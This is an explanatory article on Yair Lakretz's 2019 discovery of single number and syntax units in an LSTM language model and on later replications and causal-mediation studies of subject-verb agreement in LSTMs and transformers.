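# The influence of Yair Lakretz's single-unit analyses on neural network interpretability

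## How two units in a language model were found to carry grammatical number

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Interpretability research studies how such a network gets from the input words to its prediction. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, took a published language model with 1,300 internal units and switched the units off one at a time. They found one unit without which the model could no longer reliably match a verb to a distant singular subject, and another that had the same role for plural subjects. Yair Lakretz, the first author, worked at NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging centre in France, and the approach came from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a piece of brain tissue does from the abilities a patient loses when it is damaged. Kryvosheieva, de Varda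 and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the same basic step to seven much larger models.

A unit in a language model holds a single number at each word, computed from a weighted combination of its inputs. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of the next word in plain text, which has no labels for subjects or plurals. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020), a review of what such networks learn about grammar, gives the example of "the children went outside to", after which the network should assign a high probability to "play".

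The 2019 experiment used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), then the standard type of recurrent network. An LSTM reads a sentence from left to right, one word at a time, and cannot look back at earlier words, so it has to store whatever it will need later. Each unit has a memory cell and three gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every word. The input gate sets how much new information enters the cell, the forget gate sets how much of the old content stays (1 keeps all of it), and the output gate sets how much of the content reaches the rest of the network.

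### The number agreement task

English verbs in the present tense agree with their subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural to match "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb, differs from the subject in number, and can lead people to say "is". A program that always matches the verb to the most recent noun gets most English sentences right but this one wrong. Agreement is therefore a convenient test of whether a network follows the structure of a sentence or only the order of its words.

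Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned subject-verb agreement into a standard test for neural networks. They took about 1.35 million sentence openings from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of them, but this is less impressive than it looks, because a network given only the common nouns was wrong on just 4.2%. The gap was wider when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject. The full network's error rate was then around 6%, against 46.4% for the network given only nouns. An LSTM trained only as a language model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and a far larger one from Google failed on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and his co-authors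 concluded that training a network to predict words was not enough for it to learn agreement.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues overturned that conclusion about two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTMs on Wikipedia text in four languages, with more careful tuning, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. To rule out help from meaning (dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not), they also tested nonsense versions of each sentence, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. The English models scored 81.0% on the original sentences and 74.1% on the nonsense ones, though the English set had only 41 originals. In Italian the scores were 92.1% and 85.5%, close to the 94.5% and 88.4% of human volunteers. On the sentences of Linzen and colleagues,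 the English language model did nearly as well as the network trained only on verb number.

Scores on agreement tests don't show how the model gets its answers. Other researchers suspected that it used shortcuts, such as copying the number of the first noun in the sentence, which would let it pass many of these tests without any grasp of structure. Settling the question required examining the model's internals.

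### What researchers had seen inside networks by 2019

Researchers usually used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activity. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, proposed a version for networks too large to understand by plotting the activity of their cells. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, then applied probes to the English LSTM that Lakretz's team would later study. Their probes predicted the verb's number best from the second of the model's two layers. A probe trained at the subject worked poorly on the words that followed, while probes trained on words between the subject and the verb also worked on the other words in between. The model therefore appeared to represent number in one form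 at the subject and in another, more stable form between the subject and the verb.

A probe can show that a network encodes information, but not that the network uses it. Linzen and Baroni describe networks whose behaviour depended on only one of two properties of a sentence, although probes recovered both with high accuracy. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, surveyed the field a few months before the Lakretz paper and found most of its evidence correlational. They named Giulianelli's group as a partial exception, because it had used its probes to adjust the LSTM's activity towards the correct number just after the subject. This raised accuracy on the original English sentences from 78.1% to 85.4%, but the adjustment acted on whole layers at once and did not show which units mattered.

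Researchers had also been reporting single cells with recognisable functions, mostly found by plotting the cells' activity and inspecting it. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found a cell that switched on inside quotation marks and another that counted down the length of a line. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, found a unit that marked word boundaries. The best-known case is in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units on Amazon product reviews. A single unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units, and fixing that unit's value made the model write mostly favourable or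 mostly unfavourable reviews.

Two earlier studies came even closer to the 2019 work. Linzen and colleagues had plotted one unit that stored the number of the main subject and another that followed the most recent noun, but their network was trained directly on verb number, and they did not ablate any units. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) erased units in translation models and, with varying success, altered the tense, number or gender of a translation by changing single units. Researchers had therefore already ablated units and found meaningful single units before 2019, but nobody had traced one grammatical rule through a language model unit by unit.

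### Switching off one unit at a time

Lakretz and colleagues used Gulordava's English LSTM unchanged, with two layers of 650 units each and no extra training on agreement. In addition to the Wikipedia sentences, they built their own from fixed templates, filled at random from short word lists that included 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs and 5 prepositions. The simplest template produced sentences like "The boy greets the guy". Harder ones put adverbs, a name or a second noun between subject and verb. Each combination of singular and plural was a separate condition of 600 sentences, so they could detect a failure confined to one combination, such as singular subjects with plural attractors. They left relative clauses out of this part of the work because such clauses contain a second agreement of their own.

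Lakretz and his colleagues then ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn, fixing its activity at zero and running the tests again. Two units stood out, 776 and 988, both in the second layer, which feeds the output directly. The table shows the percentage of correct verb forms. A dash marks a loss of less than ten points, for which the paper gives no figure.

| Test | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
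|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car … (plural subject, singular attractor) | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars … (singular subject, plural attractor) | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car kindly … | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly … | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the cars … (both plural) | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately … | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
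| the boy openly and deliberately … | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

When an attractor came between the subject and the verb, ablating unit 776 lowered the model's accuracy on plural subjects most or all of the way to chance (50%), while ablating unit 988 had little effect. For singular subjects, the roles of the two units were reversed. Ablating any single unit barely affected accuracy when the verb was next to the subject or only one or two adverbs away. Lakretz and his coauthors therefore named 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit, and called the pair long-range number units. They also borrowed the term "grandmother cell" from neuroscience, where it means a neuron that represents one specific thing, such as one's grandmother.

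On the Wikipedia sentences, removing unit 776 lowered the model's accuracy by nearly 19 points, and removing unit 988 lowered it by fewer than ten. The team could easily have missed half of the mechanism if it had tested only on natural text, and it gives this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences.

The intact model also has more trouble with singular subjects than with plural ones when an attractor intervenes. Lakretz and colleagues tentatively attribute this to frequency. The plural verb form is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you", so an uncertain model would tend to predict it. This explanation does not fit one row of the table well. Without unit 776, the model's accuracy falls to 78.3% even when both nouns are plural, although the nearest noun and the frequency of the verb form both favour the right answer. Lakretz and colleagues do not discuss that case.

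Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held up when they retrained the model from different random starting points and with different settings, which makes the findings less likely to be an accident of one training run. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues later found a similar mechanism in an Italian LSTM, described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020).

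### How a unit holds on to a plural

The ablations show that the two units matter. To see how they do their work, the authors followed their gates through the sentences. The content of an LSTM memory cell changes at each word according to the rule

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

Here $C_{t-1}$ is the value already in the cell, $f_t$ the forget gate, $i_t$ the input gate, and $\tilde{C}_t$ a candidate value between −1 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its previous state. The unit passes on $h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$, where $o_t$ is the output gate and tanh squeezes the stored value into the range −1 to 1.

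This example follows the plural unit as the model processes the sentence "the boys near the car greet the guy". The values are invented, but their pattern follows the one Lakretz and his colleagues measured, in which both units, oddly, store grammatical number as a negative value. The unit's cell starts at 0.20, left over from earlier text.

| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New stored value |
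|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| boys | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.80 |
| near | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.04 |
| the | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.04 |
| car | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.04 |
| greet | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.10 |

At "boys", the forget gate drops and erases what remains of the old value, while the input gate opens and lets the plural in, so the cell's value becomes 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.80. The forget gate then stays at 1, which preserves this value. The crucial word is "car", whose candidate value is strongly positive, but the input gate is at zero, so none of it is added. If the gates had been set as they were at "boys", the cell would have jumped to about +0.71 and lost the plural.

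After "car" the model has to predict the verb, and the output gate opens. If the gate's value is 0.9, the unit outputs 0.9 × tanh(−1.04), or about −0.70. This output is multiplied by the unit's weight to each verb form and added to that form's score. A weight of −0.5 to "greet" would raise its score by 0.35, and a weight of +0.5 to "greets" would lower its score by the same amount. In the real model, the weights from both number units separate cleanly into one group for singular verb forms and another for plural forms, with signs that suit the negative code. The singular unit does the reverse of the plural unit and opens its input gate for singular subjects.

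The real gates match the textbook solution except that the input gate closes one word late, as the table shows at "near." Lakretz and his coauthors speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, whose number is marked on the second noun.

### The units that handle easy sentences

Removing the two long-range units did not ruin agreement in "the boy greets", as it would have if they carried all the information about number. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for number information in the rest of the network. They trained a linear probe on the activity of all the other units at the moment when the model reads the subject, then tested it on each later word in sentences with an attractor. Their measure runs from 1 (perfect) through 0.5 (chance) to 0 (wrong every time). The probe did well up to the article before the second noun. At the second noun its score fell towards zero because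 the rest of the network had switched to the attractor's number. The same test on either long-range unit gave high scores throughout.

The model encodes number in two ways: two units keep the subject's number, and a distributed pattern follows the most recent noun. Within that pattern, Lakretz and his coauthors identified ten second-layer units with the same clean split between their weights to singular and plural verbs, and called them short-range number units. Ablating all ten together significantly lowered accuracy on the easy sentences, compared with 1,000 ablations of ten randomly chosen units. The paper thus reports both local and distributed coding, each used for different kinds of sentences, though it is sometimes remembered only for the two units.

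The long-range and short-range units can favor different verb forms. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units nearly always held the correct number even when the model then chose the wrong verb, and suggested that the short-range units had outweighed them. They offered this as an informal observation and left the question of how the two interact for later work.

### Syntax units and the control of the gates

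This explanation depends heavily on the gates opening and closing at the right times. Something has to keep the input gate shut at "car" and let it open after the verb. A signal such as "latest noun" or "third word" wouldn't work, because the distance from subject to verb varies. Lakretz and his colleagues guessed that other units track the structure of the sentence and control the gates.

To find units that track sentence structure, the team measured syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In their example, "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are". Because words late in a sentence tend to be deeper, the team sampled its 4,033 test positions so that depth and position were uncorrelated. A regression on the activity of all units then accounted for about 85% of the variation in depth.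 The team gave the name "syntax units" to a small group whose regression weights were more than three standard deviations from the mean.

Large regression weights are again only correlational evidence, so Lakretz and his colleagues ablated the whole group of units and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating each of 1,000 random groups of the same size. Accuracy fell significantly on the Wikipedia sentences and in three of the four conditions with an attractor noun. In the fourth condition, which had a plural subject, a singular attractor and no adverb, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

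Most units in the group showed no activity pattern that the authors could interpret, but unit 1150 showed a clear one. Its value climbs from the subject onwards, stays high until the verb, and drops sharply right after it. This pattern holds when adverbs or a phrase like "near the car" separate the subject from its verb. It also holds when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, whereas a unit that simply reset at the next verb would have dropped too early.

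The connections from unit 1150 to the two number units are extreme. The authors expressed each weight as a z-score, its distance in standard deviations from the average of all the weights arriving at the same gate:

| Connection from unit 1150 | To plural unit 776 | To singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is active, between subject and verb, its positive weights push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and its negative weights push their input gates towards 0. The number units therefore keep their old values and take in nothing new, as at "car" in the worked example. Lakretz and colleagues call this a "remember flag". After the verb, unit 1150 turns negative and these effects reverse, so the number units can take in a new subject (an "update flag"). The long-range number units also inhibit each other through their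 own connections, which helps keep the model from signalling singular and plural at once.

The evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units' gates is thinner than the evidence for the number units themselves. It rests on the size of the weights and the timing of the activity. Lakretz and his colleagues did not cut the connections from 1150 or change its value to see whether the gates responded, and they do not report a separate ablation result for it. Their first round of ablations covered every unit, and only 776 and 988 stood out, so losing 1150 alone must have done less harm than losing either number unit. Other units may share its job, which would be consistent with the damage caused by ablating the whole syntax group.

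Lakretz and colleagues concluded that superficial shortcuts cannot fully explain agreement in an LSTM, and that the network had "to some extent" learned to build and use sentence structure. They conjectured that the human brain also has long-range and short-range number units, and planned to look for them. They hoped the paper would inspire more analyses of the inner dynamics of LSTMs and other sequence-processing networks, to complement the black-box methods popular at the time.

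## Replications, predictions and re-analyses in LSTM models

The detailed 2019 analysis covered one English network. Lakretz and colleagues next examined 20 Italian LSTMs, one from Gulordava's group and 19 that they trained themselves on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia with the same settings. Only the random starting weights differed, so a mechanism common to all 20 would be very unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

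Italian also made it possible to test gender agreement, which English adjectives lack. In "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is good-looking"), the adjective must be masculine to agree with the subject, even though a feminine noun comes just before the verb. If the 2019 finding was about agreement in general, a few units should encode gender too.

### Italian and French replications

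Removing units one at a time can miss a function that several units share, but 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs, too many to test. The team therefore ranked the units by the damage each removal did on its own. They then ran a "top-k" ablation, removing the top unit, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and measuring accuracy each time.

With a plural subject and a singular attractor, average accuracy across the 20 models fell to chance after two removals, and every model reached chance after fewer than four. Further removals lowered the average to about 10%, so the damaged models chose the singular verb nearly every time. Results for gender were similar, with accuracy after three removals at 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for feminine subjects with a masculine attractor.

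The Italian result is a little weaker than the English one in that removing a single unit never reduced an Italian model's accuracy to chance, whereas removing unit 776 did so in English. In Gulordava's Italian model, removing the most damaging unit, 815, lowered accuracy on plural subjects from 94% to 75%.

In 19 of the 20 models, the most important units stored number with the same pattern of gates as the English units. Seven of these 19 models used one unit for both singular and plural. Unit 815, for example, has a positive value for plural subjects and a negative value for singular ones. Training can therefore find solutions other than the separate singular and plural units found in English.

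Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, studied gender agreement in French. They trained eight LSTMs of the same size, removed each unit in turn, and tested agreement between nouns and adjectives or past participles separated by up to 11 words. In some sentences with an attractor of the other gender, removing a single unit cut accuracy by more than 40%. The same units mattered for both adjectives and participles. Sukumaran et al. report one to five critical units per model, although their table lists no more than three for any model.

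### A prediction about nested sentences

If so few units can store grammatical number over a distance, an LSTM should be unable to store two different numbers at once. In "the son that the girls near the father love avoids …", the model must store the singular number of "son" until "avoids" and the plural number of "girls" until "love". But the long-range units are already storing the number of "son" when the model reaches "girls".

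Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four kinds of Italian sentence. In the two successive kinds, the first verb comes before the second subject, so the units are free again for the second subject. In the two nested kinds, the second subject and its verb come between the first subject and its verb. Each structure had a short version, with no words between the second subject and its verb, and a long version, with a phrase containing another noun between them. The table gives the results for the second subject's verb when the two subjects differ in number. The translated examples show only the structure.

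| Structure | Example | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the *boy loves* … | almost no errors | few errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the *friend* next to the boy *knows* … | almost no errors | few errors |
| Nested, short | The son that the *boy observes* avoids … | many errors, but better than chance | more errors than on the outer verb |
| Nested, long | The son that the *girl* near the fathers *loves* avoids … | worse than chance | more errors than on the outer verb, but slightly better than chance |

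The activity of unit 815 fits these results. In successive sentences, its value returned to about zero after the first verb and then encoded the number of the second subject. In nested sentences, it encoded the number of the outer subject throughout the inner clause. The model therefore had a strong signal for the wrong number at the inner verb, which explains why it did worse than guessing. When the inner subject and verb were adjacent, the short-range units could partly compensate.

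LSTMs may instead fail on doubly nested sentences because such sentences hardly occur in ordinary text and are therefore rare in training. In response, Lakretz and his co-authors point to their work with artificial languages, in which LSTMs trained on sentences nested up to five levels deep still failed on deeper ones.

The team then tested whether people have the same limit. They showed 61 Italian-speaking psychology students 540 sentences, one word every half second, and asked them to press a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences had a verb that didn't agree in number with its subject, and a missed mistake counted as an error.

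Lakretz and colleagues had predicted that people would miss more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer verb, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. The results confirmed this. They had also predicted that errors on the inner verb would rise when a phrase separated it from its subject, as they did in the model. People made slightly more errors in that case, but the effect was not statistically significant.

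The failed prediction matters more for the theory, because it depends directly on the small number of storage units. The successful prediction has other possible explanations. Lakretz and his co-authors note that the inner verb is also harder under an established theory of sentence memory, in which readers retrieve the subject when they reach the verb. They suggest that people may have the same kind of limit at a higher level, and manage two long dependencies but not three, though they did not test sentences with three.

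In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested transformers on the nested sentences. Transformers, the network design behind current language models, can look back at earlier words directly. The English models were nearly perfect on short nested sentences, but adding three words, such as "near the cabinet", took them below chance on the inner verb for at least one combination of singular and plural nouns. Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that people in such experiments receive instructions, whereas the models had received no prompt. The Italian students had also had 40 practice sentences per session and feedback after every answer. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reports that Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter model, which then did at least as well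 as people. A 70-billion-parameter model did better than people on almost all the nested structures.

Lappin argued in 2026 that large language models exceed people on agreement. The evidence is less favourable for understanding nested sentences, which is a different skill. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), six models answered questions about such sentences less accurately as the nesting deepened. This does not undermine the explanation of the LSTM's failure, which rests on the observed activity of its units, but it does mean that a similar failure in an unprompted transformer is poor evidence for a similar mechanism.

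### Which number is the default?

Removing the number units from the Italian models made them default to the singular. Removing a gender unit from the French models damaged agreement with feminine nouns but left masculine agreement largely intact. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, had already found such an imbalance in the English LSTM, using the test sentences from the Lakretz paper.

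Their method splits every value inside the network into the part that comes from a chosen word and the part from everything else. They could then work out which verb form would score higher if only one part reached the output. They looked especially at the intercepts, the same constants for every input, which the network adds when it computes its gates and candidate values. The table shows the percentage of correct verb forms.

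| Test | Full model | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject next to verb | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural subject next to verb | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural subject, singular attractor | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The intercepts on their own produce a singular verb almost regardless of the sentence. To produce a plural verb, the model needs evidence from the subject. Jumelet and colleagues therefore conclude that the default is singular. They also found a masculine default for pronouns. The exact percentages depend on how the method divides the network's non-linear steps. An earlier version of the calculation gave 14.3 instead of 60.5 in the last column, but the direction was the same.

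Later authors nevertheless describe English models as biased towards the plural. *Language acquisition* (2023) reports a bias towards plural English verbs and cites Jumelet's paper as evidence that a default exists. The transformers that Lakretz and colleagues tested in 2022 made more errors on singular subjects than on plural ones, as does the intact English LSTM when an attractor comes between subject and verb.

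Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Plural verb forms were more than five times as common as singular ones in the LSTM's training text. Jumelet and colleagues found that this imbalance shows up in a separate set of constants, which the network adds to each word's score at the end and which favour the plural. The English LSTM thus has a singular default in its recurrent layers and a plural bias at its output, and both affect the whole model's errors. In Italian, where the plural verb form differs from the infinitive, the intact models made more errors on plural subjects.

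A singular default may also explain why removing the plural unit lowered the English model's accuracy even when both nouns were plural. If the recurrent layers produce a singular verb whenever the evidence for a plural is weak, losing the main source of that evidence would cause errors even without an attractor.

### The path from subject to verb

Ablation keeps a unit at zero throughout the sentence. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) objected in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* that this cannot show when the unit matters or how the subject's number reaches the verb. They added that zero may not be neutral, since a network could represent "no number yet" differently in different gates.

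Their alternative starts from a number-neutral subject, the midpoint between the network's vectors for, say, "boy" and "boys". They moved this vector gradually towards the real word and measured how strongly the model's preference for the correct verb responded. The chain rule of calculus then divides that response among all the routes through the network:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}=\sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{a\to b}\frac{\partial b}{\partial a}$$

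Here $x$ is the subject's vector and $q$ is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Each factor is the sensitivity of one component, $b$, to the component before it, $a$. A three-step path with sensitivities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 would contribute 0.36.

One path consistently carried the most influence. It runs from the subject through the first layer's candidate value, memory cell and output to the second layer's candidate value and memory cell, where it stays from word to word until the model predicts the verb. When the verb directly follows the subject, this path carries 47% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 33% for plural ones. When a phrase like "near the car" comes between them, its share falls to 10% and 5%, though there are 6,946 paths in that case.

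Lu and colleagues also split the long stretch in the second-layer cell into its 650 units. Two units stood out, 776 and 988, the same pair that Lakretz's team had found. Lu and colleagues identified them without removing anything, so the agreement is strong support for the 2019 result.

The two analyses differ on what the units do. In the path analysis, both units were influential for singular and plural subjects alike, even when the verb came right after the subject, whereas the 2019 ablations had linked each unit to one grammatical number and only to long distances. These findings can be reconciled, because influence measures what a unit contributes, while ablation measures what the network cannot replace. In "the boy greets", a long-range unit can contribute to the verb form and still be dispensable, because the short-range units carry the same information. Lu and his co-authors also call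 these two units the only important neurons at short range, but their comparison left out units that act outside the main path.

In their account, the model picks the wrong verb when an attractor's influence is stronger than the subject's. Both influences travel along the same kind of path, and the attractor's is usually weaker. To test this, they replaced the activity along chosen paths with its average value. On sentences with one intervening noun, accuracy fell from 87% to 51% without the subject's path and rose to 93% without the intervening noun's path. With only the subject's path kept, accuracy was 70%, so the rest of the network contributes a good deal.

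Giulianelli and colleagues, who had used their probes to correct the model's activity just after the subject, found signs of another source of error. The correction persisted over the following words and spread to gates they had not touched. It also raised accuracy on nonsense sentences from 70.7% to 75.6%, so the benefit did not depend on meaning. In sentences the model got wrong, the probes did worse at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. Lakretz's team, by contrast, had noticed that the long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the model erred. Both observations could be correct, because the probes read whole layers and Giulianelli's sentences came from Wikipedia, not templates.

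### The syntax unit

The 2019 paper's central claim, that a few units are critical for agreement over a distance, has therefore held up in two more languages, for another grammatical feature and with a different method. The work on defaults and paths changed the account of how those units contribute, but not the finding that they matter. The claim that a syntax unit controls when they store and release grammatical number has been tested far less.

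Lakretz and colleagues did not look for syntax units in the Italian model because they lacked the necessary resources. They inferred that similar units must exist, since something has to control the gates. The path analysis does not show whether they do, because it follows the number of the subject, whereas unit 1150, the syntax unit in the English model, is supposed to mark the stretch from subject to verb regardless of number.

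Of these studies, only the French one reports new candidates for syntax units. Sukumaran and colleagues clearly identify one, unit 958, in one of their eight models. A second model may also have one, but a missing entry in their table leaves it unclear whether the unit listed is a syntax unit or a gender unit. They also used a looser definition, counting a unit if removing it hurt agreement across attractors or longer distances. Unit 1150 had been called a syntax unit because its activity followed sentence structure and it had extreme connections to the gates of the number units. Sukumaran and colleagues describe the activity of unit 958 as following the clause, but they report no measurements of its connections to the gender units.

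## From ablation to causal analysis of agreement in transformers

The explanation of agreement in LSTMs depends on memory cells and gates, which transformers lack. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each word's list separately. A transformer doesn't have to store the subject's grammatical number until it reaches the verb, because its attention heads can retrieve it from an earlier position. It was therefore unclear whether single units would matter for agreement in transformers.

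Researchers moved from ablation to causal mediation analysis as they moved to transformers. Ablating a unit shows what the network can no longer do without it, but not what the unit contributed. A network that then gets plural verbs wrong may have lost the subject's number or something else it needs to produce plural verbs. Lakretz's team narrowed the possibilities by plotting what the two units stored. Causal mediation analysis tests a unit's contribution directly. The researcher runs the model on "The boy near the cars", gives one unit the value it would have had after "The boys near the cars", and measures how far the model shifts towards the plural verb.

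### Measuring what one neuron carries

Mediation analysis comes from statistics, and its use in language models follows definitions that Judea Pearl published in 2001. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. The drug has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in transformers by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probability of "she" fell to 2.4% and that of "he" rose to 31.5%. They then measured how much of this change passed through each component.

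Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, adapted the method to agreement. Their basic measure is a ratio of two verb probabilities:

$$y(u)=\frac{p(\text{verb form that is wrong for the original subject}\mid u)}{p(\text{verb form that is right for the original subject}\mid u)}$$

Here $u$ is the opening of the sentence. A value below 1 means that the model prefers the right form. The total effect is the relative change in $y$ when the subject switches between singular and plural, and the natural indirect effect is the change that passes through one neuron, $z$:

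$$\text{TE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{swap}}}{y_{\text{null}}}-1\right]\qquad\qquad \text{NIE}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{swap}}}}{y_{\text{null}}}-1\right]$$

"Null" is the original sentence, and "swap" is the sentence with the other subject. The second formula keeps the original sentence and sets only $z$ to its value from the swapped one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many sentences and verbs.

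In this example with invented numbers, the neuron has the value −0.1 after "The boy near the cars" and 0.9 after "The boys near the cars".

| Sentence opening | Neuron's value | "greets" | "greet" | Ratio $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars | −0.1 (its own) | 8% | 2% | 0.25 |
| The boys near the cars | 0.9 (its own) | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| The boy near the cars | 0.9 (from "boys") | 6% | 3% | 0.50 |
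| The boy near the cars | 0 (ablated) | 7.9% | 2.1% | 0.27 |

The total effect is 10/0.25 − 1 = 39. The neuron's indirect effect is 0.50/0.25 − 1 = 1, so changing this neuron alone doubles the ratio. A neuron that carries no information about number would score 0, and one that favours the wrong verb form would score below 0. Ablating this neuron has little effect, because zero is close to its normal value for a singular subject. Neither change would affect accuracy, because the model still prefers "greets" after both.

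The effects of single neurons don't add up to the effect of the whole network. In the small version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of all neurons on gender bias summed to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Part of the gap arises because effects on a ratio multiply, so two neurons that each double it will quadruple it together. Still, ranking neurons by their individual effects can miss those that matter mainly in combination.

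### Adjacent and separated subjects in GPT-2

Finlayson and colleagues built their sentences from the 2019 templates, with a larger vocabulary and added relative clauses. They sampled 300 openings for each of six structures and tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 6 to 48 layers, along with Transformer-XL and XLNet.

When the verb came right after the subject, total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. Adverbs between subject and verb raised the effects, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Phrases and clauses with a second noun lowered them. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects, even though earlier studies had found that larger models choose the right verb more often. The two measures can diverge because accuracy depends only on which verb form the model finds more likely, while the total effect depends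 on how much more likely it is.

The neurons' indirect effects followed two patterns. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects of the strongest neurons rose steadily towards the last layer. When other words separated them, the effects peaked at the input and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same contrast. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign of two mechanisms and compare it with the short-range and long-range units of the LSTM.

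The parallel is loose, because one adverb was enough to produce the second pattern in GPT-2, whereas the LSTM still handled one or two adverbs with little trouble when either long-range unit was removed. XLNet, which is trained to predict a sentence's words in many different orders, showed a single pattern for all structures. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this training kept it from developing a separate mechanism for adjacent words.

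In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest neurons in each layer had smaller effects, and the peaks spread over more layers. The team concluded that larger models distribute agreement over more neurons, but it tested neurons only one at a time. It found no consistent pattern in the attention heads.

GPT-2 also preferred the right verb more strongly when the subject was plural. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the plural is the default. They cite Jumelet's study of the LSTM for a similar finding, although that study found a plural bias only at the output.

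### Neurons shared across languages

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, translated a subset of these sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They compared XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, with multilingual BERT, which fills in blanks, and with BERT-type models for single languages. They stress that their interventions set a neuron to values it has when the model processes ordinary sentences, whereas a fixed value such as zero may never occur.

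The two patterns appeared in every language. Part of the difference between them may come from the transformer's design. Vig and colleagues changed neurons only at the position of the swapped word. If the agreement studies did the same at the subject, a neuron in the last layer could affect the next word only when the subject was also the last word read. This would explain why the effect drops to zero in GPT-2 when other words separate the subject from the verb. It cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT also showed two patterns, and it predicts the verb at a separate blank even when the verb directly follows its subject. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether there are two mechanisms or a single mechanism whose output the model uses in two ways.

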